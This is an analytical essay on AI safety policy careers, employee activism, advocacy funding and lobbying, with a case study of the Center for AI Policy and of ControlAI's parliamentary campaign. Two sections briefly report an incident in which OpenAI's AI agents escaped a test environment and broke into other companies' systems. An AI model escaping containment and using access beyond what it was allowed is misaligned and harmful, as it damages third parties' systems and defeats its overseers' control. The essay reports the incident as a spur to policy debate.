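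In spring 2024 several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, resigned and complained of a lack of support. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its computing power, but reportedly didn't provide it. After the resignations, the company dissolved the team. Those who left did warn the public and help a competitor they trusted more. Fortune (2024) took one researcher's move to a similar job at Anthropic as a sign that a reputation for safety could help companies recruit. But resignations can also increase competition. Seven people left OpenAI in 2021, partly over differences about safety, and founded Anthropic, which became another strong rival to OpenAI.

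An employee can now report some dangers without resigning. California's SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the act. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to silence them. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The act does not protect staff who tell a journalist. Employees in other roles must rely on general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking, and much of what worries safety researchers is legal.

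Even good legal protection would not make whistleblowing a strong reason to join. The Forum contributor who always advises against these jobs points out that companies reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, and that a known whistleblower can usually act only once, because colleagues will then keep such information from her. A potential whistleblower may also wait too long for unmistakable proof, since evidence that alarms a specialist can look ambiguous to a legislator.

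### What employee letters have achieved

On 28 July 2026, employees of several rival developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement about AI that automates AI research. They warned that capabilities could advance faster than anyone could understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing this work, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that many signatories wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

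On launch day, akrolsmir (2026) posted a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier*. It has 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The OpenAI signatories include Dean Ball, the policy analyst who worried about locking in bad regulation. Almost a quarter of all signatories (267) withheld their names, even though Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed openly. OpenAI also endorsed the effort as a company, in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

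The signatories addressed Washington because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone. An agreement among the companies to slow down together could break competition law, a problem the proposed antitrust waiver addresses. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing exemptions only partly cover a joint slowdown.

Support from politicians and executives followed quickly. Within a week Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, had backed the signatories and called for mandatory rules (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). In September Dario Amodei published his call for slower development. By 30 November he was asking for much more than the employees had. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, he asked Congress to let the government temporarily halt the development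 of dangerous models. He also wanted developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their newest models to train the next ones.

It is hard to give the employees much credit for these later demands. A week before they published, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Amodei cited the same incident in September. He had also signed the July statement, so his later essay isn't evidence that employees changed their employer's mind.

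The statement may have had a less visible effect. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. If Fudenberg and Koh are right that restraint can depend on what each firm expects of its rivals, such common knowledge has some value even before any law passes.

Letters that management doesn't welcome are a better test of employees' influence. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* describes a letter in which nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. The companies were reportedly negotiating an arrangement that Anthropic had refused, so they could have lost a contract by agreeing with their staff.

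The clearest case of staff power at OpenAI came in late 2023, after the non-profit board dismissed Altman and accused him of dishonesty. Employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. Employees can evidently overrule the people formally in charge if enough of them are willing to leave. Here they used that power to reinstate the chief executive against the wishes of a board whose job was to put the charity's mission first.

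### Working in government

Government work offers authority that a developer's junior staff lack. In the two months before the employees published their statement, the Trump administration restricted several frontier models. Nolan recounts that Anthropic had to suspend two of them for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Few employee campaigns have had such a direct effect. However, Nolan also describes a process with few rules and little transparency, and a junior official may have to carry out decisions she neither made nor understands.

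80,000 Hours recommends working at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or the UK AI Security Institute, which both employ people for research and governance. They struggle to match AI developers' salaries, but people who have worked for developers sometimes join them. Jade Leung, for example, once led governance work at OpenAI and later became the UK institute's chief technology officer.

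An official gives up some freedom to publish and campaign, and must work on what the government of the day wants. In June 2025, for example, the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute and gave it a mission that put more weight on innovation and national competitiveness. Gaining authority usually takes years, though a specialist can have influence sooner in a small office, such as the EU team that started with 38 people. An official may come to judge a proposal by whether it protects her agency's powers and spares it blame. If she depends on companies for information, or hopes to work for one later, she also has a reason to avoid quarrels with them.

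### Research institutes and advocacy groups

A research institute offers time to think and more freedom to publish. Its staff usually have less inside information than a developer's staff and no power to make anyone act. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* and similar lists came out quickly, but a report can take a year and then go unread in government. Researchers come to value what wins the respect of other researchers. One newcomer to policy work found it hard to write anything short after reading long institute reports, because they had set such a high standard.

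The choice of institute affects whom a researcher can reach. *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* describes a move from Open Philanthropy to a think tank whose network was well outside the usual AI-risk circles and included people who understood international affairs. Staff of a specialist AI safety institute may agree with one another more easily but have more trouble getting a hearing elsewhere.

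Some researchers may soon see much more of what goes on inside developers. Amodei has proposed that companies give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. Anthropic has begun to do this, and had outsiders evaluate its latest model before release, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026). An evaluator could then learn about internal risks without owning the company's shares. But unless a law required the company to give her access, she would still depend on its permission, which could make her hesitate to publish a harsh finding.

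A newcomer to an advocacy group can be meeting decision-makers within months. She learns which objections legislators raise and which committee could block a bill. But she has to defend the group's demand in public, even if she privately doubts it. Her employer needs victories to show supporters, so she may start to count a weakened bill as a success or to see opponents as less honest than they are. These jobs are scarce, and they suit someone who already believes in a particular demand better than someone still deciding what to believe.

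### How hard it is to get in

The Federation of American Scientists had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 AI safety fellowship. Many of them may also have applied elsewhere, so the figure can't be used to estimate how many people are looking for work in the field. But it suggests that applicants need more than enthusiasm and background reading to stand out.

Entry routes can also disappear. In 2023 an EA Forum contributor complained that several organisations, including Rethink Priorities, had no summer research programme that year for people starting out in AI strategy and governance. Readers disagreed about whether the shortage was of money, mentors or strong proposals. Alternatives included the Horizon and RAND fellowships in the United States and a programme that placed people in European think tanks.

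A field can have many entry-level applicants and still be short of good staff, because employers often want experience that newcomers have had no chance to get. Other Forum contributors thought advisers should be franker about the odds, especially with people who can't afford months without pay. They also noticed that applicants who had relied on effective altruist courses were at a disadvantage outside the movement, where they competed with people who had done a wider range of work. Machine-learning skills are useful in many industries if a safety career doesn't work out. Knowledge of AI strategy is in less demand, so a policy newcomer has good reason to learn something else as well, such as law, drafting or public procurement.

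### Building seniority or acting now

In 2021 Muehlhauser advised people to choose jobs partly for what they would learn and the credibility they would gain. Experts couldn't agree on which intermediate goals were good, so he thought many people could do the most by serving well for years and reaching positions where they could act once the goals became clearer. He expected the most important decisions to fall in a period of perhaps 2 to 15 years, most likely beginning between 2025 and 2060, and he expected national-security officials and the companies with the most computing power to make many of them.

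A later contributor to the EA Forum passed on similar advice from a political scientist outside the movement, who thought effective altruists pushed too many promising people to found organisations or live from grant to grant. The political scientist thought a stable job at an ordinary institution, such as the OECD or an EU body, would teach these people more about how policy works and help them make allies in neighbouring fields, who could be useful even if powerful AI came soon.

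The opposing argument is that there may be no time for an apprenticeship. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* work at companies that believe they could be close to automating AI research. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells staff at frontier developers that they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon". If the main decisions come in the next three years, a graduate who plans to be a senior official in fifteen years will be too late to influence them from that position.

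A simple sum with invented values shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose the slow path is worth 10 if the key decisions come after she reaches a senior post, and 1 if they come before. The fast path, such as joining an advocacy group now, is worth 3 either way. If *p* is the chance that the decisions come early, the slow path is worth

10 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 10 − 9*p*.

This exceeds 3 if *p* is below 7/9, or about 78 per cent. On these values, someone who puts the chance of early decisions at 60 per cent should still take the slow path, which is then worth 4.6.

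That result assumes she will become senior if she has time, but most people who enter a ministry never run it. Suppose she has only an even chance of reaching the top, and the slow path is worth 1 if she doesn't. The slow path is then worth 5.5 if decisions come late, and is the better choice only if *p* is below about 56 per cent. With a one-in-three chance of promotion, the threshold falls to about 33 per cent. More generally, the slow path is better only if she has at least a 22 per cent chance of becoming senior before the key decisions. Estimating that chance is more useful than estimating when powerful AI will arrive, because she must also consider her own prospects.

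The sum leaves out the harm she might do. Someone who joins a developer may speed up dangerous work, and an inexperienced advocate may spoil a good proposal, so either path could have a negative value. The sum also leaves out changes in her goals. By the time she has authority, she may have absorbed her institution's interests and no longer want to use that authority as she had planned. On the other hand, she can change course, and two years at an advocacy group might help her get a government job. A civil servant whose office suddenly starts writing AI rules can affect the text without being senior.

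The key decisions are also spread over time. An early law can determine which agency has the staff and powers to act later, so people on the fast path may create the senior posts that others will fill. The value of either path therefore depends on how many people are already on it. If most newcomers expect a crisis within three years and choose campaigning, one more person learning how a budget office works may be worth more than the sum suggests.

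## Who pays for AI policy work, and how that shapes it

Grants fund most AI policy work outside government and the AI companies, because research institutes and advocacy groups have little to sell. In AI safety, five funders have supplied most of the money: Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In November 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, a name it considered better suited to a funder and adviser working with many donors (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

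There are so few funders that a group will probably close if all of them turn it down. Five refusals are also weaker evidence against a group than they seem, because funders often rely on what other people in the field tell them. One adviser to the Survival and Flourishing Fund admitted knowing little about Washington and mostly deferring to people who worked there.

### What the Center for AI Policy did

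The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) promised in its founding announcement of August 2023 to build a "stop button for AI" inside the US government. It proposed a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems, monitor the hardware they run on and shut down frontier development in a clear emergency. Developers would be strictly liable for extreme harms, meaning they would pay even if they had been careful. CAIP thought many other groups were developing ideas and gathering influence for later use. It wanted to write legal text and lobby immediately, and to tell officials openly that it feared human extinction. Its first funding came from private donors and Lightspeed Grants.

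Four volunteers with no political experience had started CAIP that June. Much of this team left soon after it made its first professional hires in the winter. Jason Green-Lowe had joined to write legislation but ended up running the organisation, recruiting staff and writing grant applications. CAIP averaged about six full-time staff and reached ten only in January 2025.

CAIP published its model bill in April 2024. A second edition a year later relied more on private auditors and less on a new bureaucracy, to make the bill easier for Republicans to support. CAIP knew a licensing law was a lot to ask, so it also drafted smaller bills on whistleblowers, cybersecurity and planning for frontier models.

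In two years, CAIP's staff held 406 meetings with congressional offices, about four a week. They also ran eight briefings, which reached more than 150 congressional aides, and a day of demonstrations at which 14 university teams showed aides what could go wrong with AI. Three offices accepted CAIP's edits to draft bills. The edits included giving a safety office more powers, making safety officials financially independent, and assigning new authority to an agency able to use it. None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe didn't name the offices because that would have broken Washington's norms, so outsiders can't check how much the edits mattered.

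CAIP also endorsed about a dozen bills. It was the only listed endorser of the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories to check who was buying synthetic DNA. The lack of other endorsers is striking, because endorsing a bill takes little effort and this one was cheap and fairly uncontroversial.

Green-Lowe put CAIP's total cost at about $2 million, or roughly $5,000 per congressional meeting if all of its spending is counted toward the meetings. A former staff member wrote that nobody really knows whether the work had an impact. CAIP had expected most of its influence to come after an AI accident, when legislators who already knew its staff might ask them for a plan. CAIP had been closed for about a year when the break-in by OpenAI's agents happened in July 2026.

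### Why CAIP ran out of money

CAIP raised money easily in 2024, when several donors promised six-figure sums after a half-hour video call. Green-Lowe estimated that it took 80 hours to find a new employee and one hour to raise the money for her salary. In 2025 CAIP's income fell by more than half. By May it had $150,000 in the bank and was spending $133,000 a month. Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and the LTFF had all declined to fund it, and CAIP soon stopped work.

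CAIP was partly to blame. It lacked technical expertise, hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them. Its staff disagreed about its direction, and two of the founding team left early. People who knew the funders told the former staff member that these faults mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. Nobody consulted thought CAIP had done more harm than good.

The other explanation is that funders demanded more of advocacy groups than of researchers. Open Philanthropy's rejection letter, which Green-Lowe published, supports both explanations. The funder praised CAIP's policy ideas but doubted its "political aptitudes" and thought its lobbying record was too weak. It also said it set an "especially high bar" for groups of CAIP's legal type, partly because less favourable tax treatment made donations to them scarce.

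Some funders did support advocacy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported CAIP and several similar groups, and Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a bipartisan advocacy group, in August 2024. A better-run CAIP could therefore probably have survived. It is harder to say whether a research institute with the same faults would have lost its funding, because funders rarely publish their reasons for turning anyone down.

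That secrecy made CAIP's public appeal for funds hard to judge. One reader warned of adverse selection, in which the options left after better-informed buyers have chosen tend to be worse than average. Big funders often know things that small donors don't, and they have reasons not to criticise a group in public. Another reader thought CAIP was probably the best use of extra money in the field and gave $10,000.

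A third would give only if others did too, since a relationship with Congress is worth little if the group closes a month later. This is a collective action problem among donors. CAIP's appeal on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, partly solved it by collecting pledges only if they reached $50,000. But that amount would have funded the whole team for less than two weeks.

### Three researchers for every advocate

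In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, Green-Lowe argued that CAIP's closure was part of a wider imbalance between research and advocacy. He counted 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

He took the figures from organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He split managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisation did. He left out government employees, most professors, people working on technical safety, and anyone who thought AI companies should be left alone. He often made what he called a snap judgement about whether somebody worked on AI governance.

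He also left out CAIP's ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs. The table shows how much this and some of his other choices matter.

| Version of the count | Researchers | Advocates | Researchers per advocate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's own figures | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| CAIP's ten staff added as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| A tenth of researchers' time counted as advocacy, at half the usual effect | 182.25 | 65.9 | 2.8 |
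| 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, added as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| 64 researchers at three British institutes added | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |

Researchers outnumber advocates by a wide margin in every version. The list itself is more open to doubt, since Green-Lowe kept it private. He did so because some organisations that worry about catastrophic risk present themselves as ordinary think tanks, and others fear attacks from politicians. He thought this discretion was misguided but didn't want a dispute about it to distract from his argument, so he offered to show the list to people he trusted who had a specific question. As a fundraiser, he also had an interest in the result, so an independent recount would be useful.

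The former CAIP staff member made a similar claim about money, that less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding goes to advocacy, but was 90 per cent confident only that the true share lay between 1 and 15 per cent. Publicly listed grants suggested less than 2 per cent, but funders don't list every grant, and some say they may leave out political ones. The best guess of 2.5 per cent came from an unnamed person familiar with the field. That estimate counts only direct advocacy by groups that are allowed to lobby freely, as a share of all AI safety spending, including technical research.

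Total spending was probably about $800 million a year, which would put advocacy spending at $20 million. CAIP's minimum budget was $1.6 million for ten people. At that rate, $20 million would pay for 125 staff, more than twice the number of advocates Green-Lowe found. Other groups may spend more per person, for instance on advertising, but the spending and headcount estimates are hard to reconcile.

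### Would more advocates help?

Green-Lowe argues for reversing the ratio by comparing the field to building houses. One surveyor can make a thousand builders more productive, but it would be absurd for a crew of two to include a full-time surveyor, because the value of a supporting job depends on how many people it supports. He thinks the central task in AI governance is to change developers' incentives, which only governments can do reliably. He places advocates one step away from that task because they persuade governments, people who draft bills two steps away, people who comment on proposals three, and people who write general papers about AI risk four. He would have 10 or 20 per cent of the field drafting and most of the rest lobbying.

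The right ratio of researchers to advocates depends on how quickly extra research stops being useful, so the comparison doesn't settle it. Suppose that results equal the number of advocates multiplied by the square root of the number of researchers, so that each new researcher adds less than the one before. Green-Lowe's 258 people would then achieve the most as 172 advocates and 86 researchers, about twice as much as they do now. Under formulas of this kind, the present split is right only if a 1 per cent increase in research improves results 3.6 times as much as a 1 per cent increase in advocacy. That is hard to believe in a field where finished proposals go unused. But research also lasts, since advocates in other countries and later years can use the same paper.

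The main objection to funding more advocacy is that research is safer. A bad research grant usually just wastes money, while a bad campaign can lock in a poor law or turn one party against the whole subject. Suppose a successful campaign does 10 units of good if its demand is sound and 10 units of harm if it isn't. With a 60 per cent chance that the demand is sound, the campaign is worth 2 units on average (6 − 4). Research that raises the chance to 70 per cent doubles that to 4 (7 − 3). If the chance is below 50 per cent, hiring more advocates makes things worse on average.

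This is a good reason to pay for research on whether particular demands would help, though that research is useless unless somebody campaigns. It is a weaker reason to fund general papers about AI risk, which seldom show whether a given bill is sound. Refusing to fund advocacy doesn't keep AI out of party politics, because companies, unions and politicians will fight over it anyway. A funder therefore has to compare a careful advocate's campaign with the campaigns that will happen without it.

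### How funders choose

Green-Lowe suspected that funders favoured research because so many of their staff came from it. He looked up the people who assessed AI safety grants at the five funders and found one clear expert in political advocacy. He counted each of five borderline cases as half an expert, and each of ten people with minor experience as 15 per cent of an expert. The total was the equivalent of five advocacy experts and 19 researchers, a ratio of almost one to four.

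He chose the weights himself. If minor experience counted for half, there would be 8.5 experts and the ratio would fall to 2.2. He also counted recent graduates as researchers because he thought university had shaped their outlook. Researchers were clearly in the majority, but that doesn't prove they favoured other researchers. A funder that sincerely thought research more useful would also hire researchers and fund research. Open Philanthropy hired a governance expert in April 2025, and Longview advertised for an AI policy specialist soon afterwards.

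Green-Lowe's complaint about procedure was better supported. In an earlier job he had helped counties distribute money for homelessness services. Applicants knew the scoring rules in advance, such as up to 3 points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to 8 for providing as many apartments as promised. AI safety funders gave him nothing similar. Open Philanthropy publishes a list of criteria but weighs them "holistically". The LTFF's assessors score each application from −5 to +5 but have no common rules for choosing the score. At one point the fund supported applications that averaged more than 2.9. Green-Lowe never learned how many meetings or edited bills a funder expected for its money. If he had known in 2023, he wrote, he might have changed CAIP's work or turned the job down.

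One funder answered that publishing targets encourages people to game them. For example, a group scored on meetings could arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe replied that funders could also score the quality of meetings, and could overrule the total if they explained why. But nobody can observe how much a meeting reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe the way a county can count apartments. A detailed scoring system might therefore reward whatever is easiest to count, which would often be published reports. Giving applicants written reasons would avoid much of this problem and still show them what they had done wrong.

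An LTFF manager suggested measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A project that reduced the risk by 0.01 per cent would be worth 100 of them. The manager later concluded that such estimates were too hard to get right and that funders mostly had to rely on judgement. Green-Lowe thought even a rough order-of-magnitude estimate would help. If funders couldn't produce one, he argued, they had little basis for choosing between individual grants.

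### How tax law narrows the pool of donors

Under US tax law, donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity from their taxable income, but the charity can do only a limited amount of lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) non-profit can lobby without limit for its social purpose, but its donors get no deduction.

Many charities can choose a sliding scale that limits their lobbying spending to 20 per cent of the first $500,000 of their annual budget, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to $1 million in total. A charity with CAIP's $1.6 million budget could spend $230,000 on lobbying. Green-Lowe estimated that a charity could have done only 40 per cent of CAIP's work, so CAIP needed the other legal form for about $960,000 of its annual spending.

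The 2026 essay *stop donating to ai safety research* calculates what the difference costs a donor. Someone with an income of $5 million gives $1 million in cash to a charity. Under rules that took effect in 2026, she can't deduct the first $25,000 of the gift, which is 0.5 per cent of her income. She deducts the other $975,000 at 35 per cent and saves $341,250 in federal tax, so the gift costs her $658,750. At the same cost to herself, she could give $658,750 to a 501(c)(4). To be the better choice, the advocacy group has to do about one and a half times as much good with each dollar.

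The disadvantage disappears for smaller gifts. A donor with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 can't deduct any of it, so the gift costs her the same whichever kind of group she chooses. The calculation changes if she gives shares, because of capital gains tax. Even specialists find these rules confusing. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* at first described campaign donations as a way to avoid taxes, until a reader pointed out that they are not deductible.

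Institutions face tighter limits than individuals. Private foundations, employers' matching schemes and donor-advised funds (accounts that hold money already set aside for charity) often can't give to a 501(c)(4). The former CAIP staff member estimated that this makes about 38 per cent of American giving unavailable to such groups. Manifund is a charity and could pass on only a limited amount to lobbying groups, so it initially committed just $50,000 of that allowance to CAIP. CAIP tried to avoid these limits by setting up a partner charity, and a private donor pledged money to it, but the tax authorities had not approved the charity when CAIP ran short of money.

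Tax law explains only part of the shortage. One reader of *stop donating to ai safety research* pointed out that several charities that campaign about extinction risk, such as PauseAI US, also struggle to raise money, although gifts to them are deductible. The reader blamed big funders' dislike of the message. The essay's author agreed that the distinction between research and advocacy matters more than the legal form.

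### Funders with a stake in the companies

Some funders of AI safety work have financial or family ties to companies that a strict law would restrain. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of Coefficient Giving's work, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led that investment round. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president.

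Critics on the EA Forum suggested that ties like these might make funders reluctant to pay for pressure on AI companies. A donor who plans to give away his gains still has a reason to want larger ones, and founders and investors take pride in their companies. The critics didn't accuse anyone of greed, since Moskovitz is giving most of his money away. They also thought a funder might choose staff who already trust the developers, and so would never need to tell them what to think.

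CAIP's case gives this suspicion limited support. Tallinn's fund backed CAIP and PauseAI even though he had invested in Anthropic. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024, before it turned CAIP down. A simpler explanation is that some funders believe developers can behave responsibly and see lobbying against them as premature. Friendships or investments could have influenced that belief, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

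Funders have some safeguards against conflicts of interest. An LTFF manager described a norm under which assessors definitely withdraw from a decision about a romantic partner, very probably withdraw for a housemate or colleague, and probably for a close friend. They normally just disclose other relationships. Open Philanthropy admitted in 2016 that it was sometimes hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it. These rules cover ties between the assessor and the applicant, but not cases where the assessor's main donor owns part of a company that the applicant wants to regulate. A funder could reduce that conflict by publishing its donors' holdings in AI companies and having people with no connection to those companies assess the applications.

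### What changed in 2026

The largest known change in funding came from Anthropic, an AI developer, which gave $20 million to Public First Action, a new bipartisan 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards, child safety and help for workers. The gift equals the best guess for a year's spending on AI safety advocacy before it. Advocates who had complained of a lack of money now have a well-funded ally, but a group that began with a developer's money will find it harder to convince sceptical legislators that it represents the public.

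Foundations have moved less. *stop donating to ai safety research* counted only three grants for policy work among the 158 that Coefficient Giving's AI fund made in 2025. A reader listed five more of over $1 million each, including grants to GovAI and the Center for a New American Security, which the count had missed because it relied on a search for the word "policy". All five went to charities, so they don't undermine the paper's main point that the funder rarely backs groups that can lobby without limit. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, which closed in January 2026, offered money for AI governance projects, including research and training. *ai safety funder bulletin* reports that the LTFF is in transition and may pay late, and that an organisation founded in 2022 to train people in AI safety began making fast grants in 2026.

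A much larger sum may come from staff at AI developers. Transformer reports that many earn high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and occasionally millions, and have pledged to donate much of it. Anthropic's listing should greatly increase what its staff can give, although employees usually have to wait some months after a listing before they can sell their shares. Developers' staff can give to any group they like, unlike most foundations. But their shares give them a more direct interest in the outcome of AI policy than any foundation has, and a law that mainly burdened their employer's rivals could make them richer.

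The field may not be ready for the money. Some months before the listing, Leicht argued in *The Flood* that only a handful of Washington groups could absorb it, and that most of them followed the same strategy. His example was the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strongest state rules on frontier AI into federal law and funded the government's AI testing centre, in exchange for pre-empting many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which is connected to the Public First network, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht feared that such campaigns would discourage legislators from proposing new ideas.

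Leicht admits that he liked the draft, and people who think pre-emption is too big a concession will consider those advertisements money well spent. There is also a case for concentrating money in one or two groups, because a divided movement can end up lobbying against itself. Leicht accepts that risk because he thinks nobody yet knows which safety law is best. He wants several groups with different politics to compete, and he advises future donors to announce now what they will fund, so that organisations have time to form.

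New organisations will need people as well as money. In 2025 the field had more than ten fellowships for researchers but none that led directly into advocacy, and most of its advocates had at least ten years' experience. Yet in 2026 a British lobbyist with five or six years' experience and good government contacts wrote that they had looked for a job in AI safety for six months to a year and seen only one or two suitable ones.

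## Getting a hearing from legislators and officials

Jason Green-Lowe estimated that the average congressional aide has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. Nobody has measured this, and aides on technology committees must spend far longer, but CAIP's meetings suggest that many offices knew very little. In December 2024, at least five offices, including some on the Judiciary Committee, had not realised that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. In April 2025, the director of a district office asked for material to help explain what a data centre is.

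British legislators have little more help. MPs typically employ three to five people, many of whom deal mainly with constituents' problems, and some peers employ nobody. García Martínez (2025) briefed more than 70 parliamentarians for ControlAI, a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence (AI that could outcompete humanity and that nobody could control). In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she estimates that 80 to 85 per cent of them were only somewhat familiar with AI. One aide told her that ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes.

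Some funders hesitate to support more advocacy groups because they think the groups compete for legislators' time. The former CAIP staff member thought it more likely that legislators who become interested in the subject will make more time for it. Representative Bill Foster, for example, came to CAIP's day of demonstrations and later attended other AI safety events. But Foster is a physicist and may have needed little persuading. An aide with half an hour a year for the subject probably does have to turn some groups away.

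### How to get a meeting, and a second one

García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow. Writing to everyone worked better than she expected. She kept following up when nobody replied, because a busy office tends to answer whatever is at the top of the inbox, and she reports that nobody got angry. At the end of meetings, she tried to ask which colleagues might also be interested.

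Political donations also help people get access to senior policymakers. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet its local members. Everyone due to attend had donated to political campaigns, but the group revealed this only to a randomly chosen set of offices. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their office knew the attendees were donors. A small group that can't bring donors has to make up for this with persistence.

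An aide has reason to call an advocate again if the first meeting gave the office something it could use. Legislators have to explain their positions to constituents and colleagues in their own words, so García Martínez relies on short lines they will remember, such as "AI is grown, not built". She also brings recent press articles, which legislators often ask to keep. One parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what a single member could do, and she now explains practical next steps much earlier. She gives every party the same message, since an advocate who changes it to please one office will lose the trust of others.

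Friendly meetings can mislead an advocate, because politicians seldom tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time. García Martínez therefore looks for actions from them, such as an introduction to a colleague or an offer to host an event. Green-Lowe suggested that researchers who think they influence policy ask themselves which officials they spoke to that month and whether any promised to do something.

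Officials who would have to carry out a policy need a workable plan as well as a memorable argument. A doctoral researcher who works on AI policy with governments has seen many good proposals fail because their writers never asked how a large organisation would implement them. CAIP learned this when officials asked which department would house its proposed office.

### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

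ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in late 2024, when it had no contacts among them. Two of its staff usually spent about 45 minutes explaining the danger from AI and then asked the politician to support a public statement. The statement notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It adds that superintelligence would threaten national and global security, and calls on the government to deliver its promised binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

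By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had met about 70 politicians, and about one in three had agreed to support the campaign. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them to staff alone, and the campaign had more than 100 supporters. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she recalls that the first ten or so supporters were the hardest to win because nobody wanted to go first. Support then grew in step with the number of briefings until it reached 40 or 50. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and each new signature took less work.

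The most detailed count, in lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, is 125 signatories by 5 May 2026: 93 in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Fortune (2026) still gave the total as more than 125 at the end of July. About three full-time staff did the briefing. The paper discloses that it was written by members of a group that works with ControlAI, and that ControlAI had the chance to comment on a draft.

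They report that about 48.5 per cent of politicians who had not already signed did so after a meeting. Even if all of the 160 or so meetings were with new people, that would explain fewer than 80 of the 125 signatures. The others must have signed by email or before their meeting began, which fits the claim that support had started to spread by itself. The rise from one in three to almost one in two isn't proof of a better pitch, because colleagues may already have partly persuaded the people who agreed to later meetings.

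ControlAI's campaign gained supporters quickly by British standards. Zero Hour, which asks parliamentarians to back a climate and nature bill, gained about 45 a year, roughly half ControlAI's rate. ControlAI's record looks less exceptional if we count only MPs. It had about 46 after sixteen months, while the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 in about a year. But unlike ControlAI, the People's Pledge had a popular cause and well-connected leaders.

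### What a signature is worth

A signature shows that a politician is willing to be publicly associated with the word "extinction". This makes signing less risky for the next person, and the campaign can remind the signatory of it later. It doesn't show that the politician would defy the party leadership or put AI ahead of other causes. The wording also leaves room for different views, since signatories acknowledge that eminent people have warned of extinction without having to agree with them, and ask for regulation without saying what kind.

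Specific proposals are a better test of support than signatures on a statement. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. Even if all eleven had signed ControlAI's statement, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs who signed it. The other signatories did not necessarily oppose the amendment, since some may never have been asked to co-sponsor it.

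In September Lord Clement-Jones, another ControlAI supporter, proposed a similar "kill switch" in the House of Lords. The government rejected the idea, saying that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

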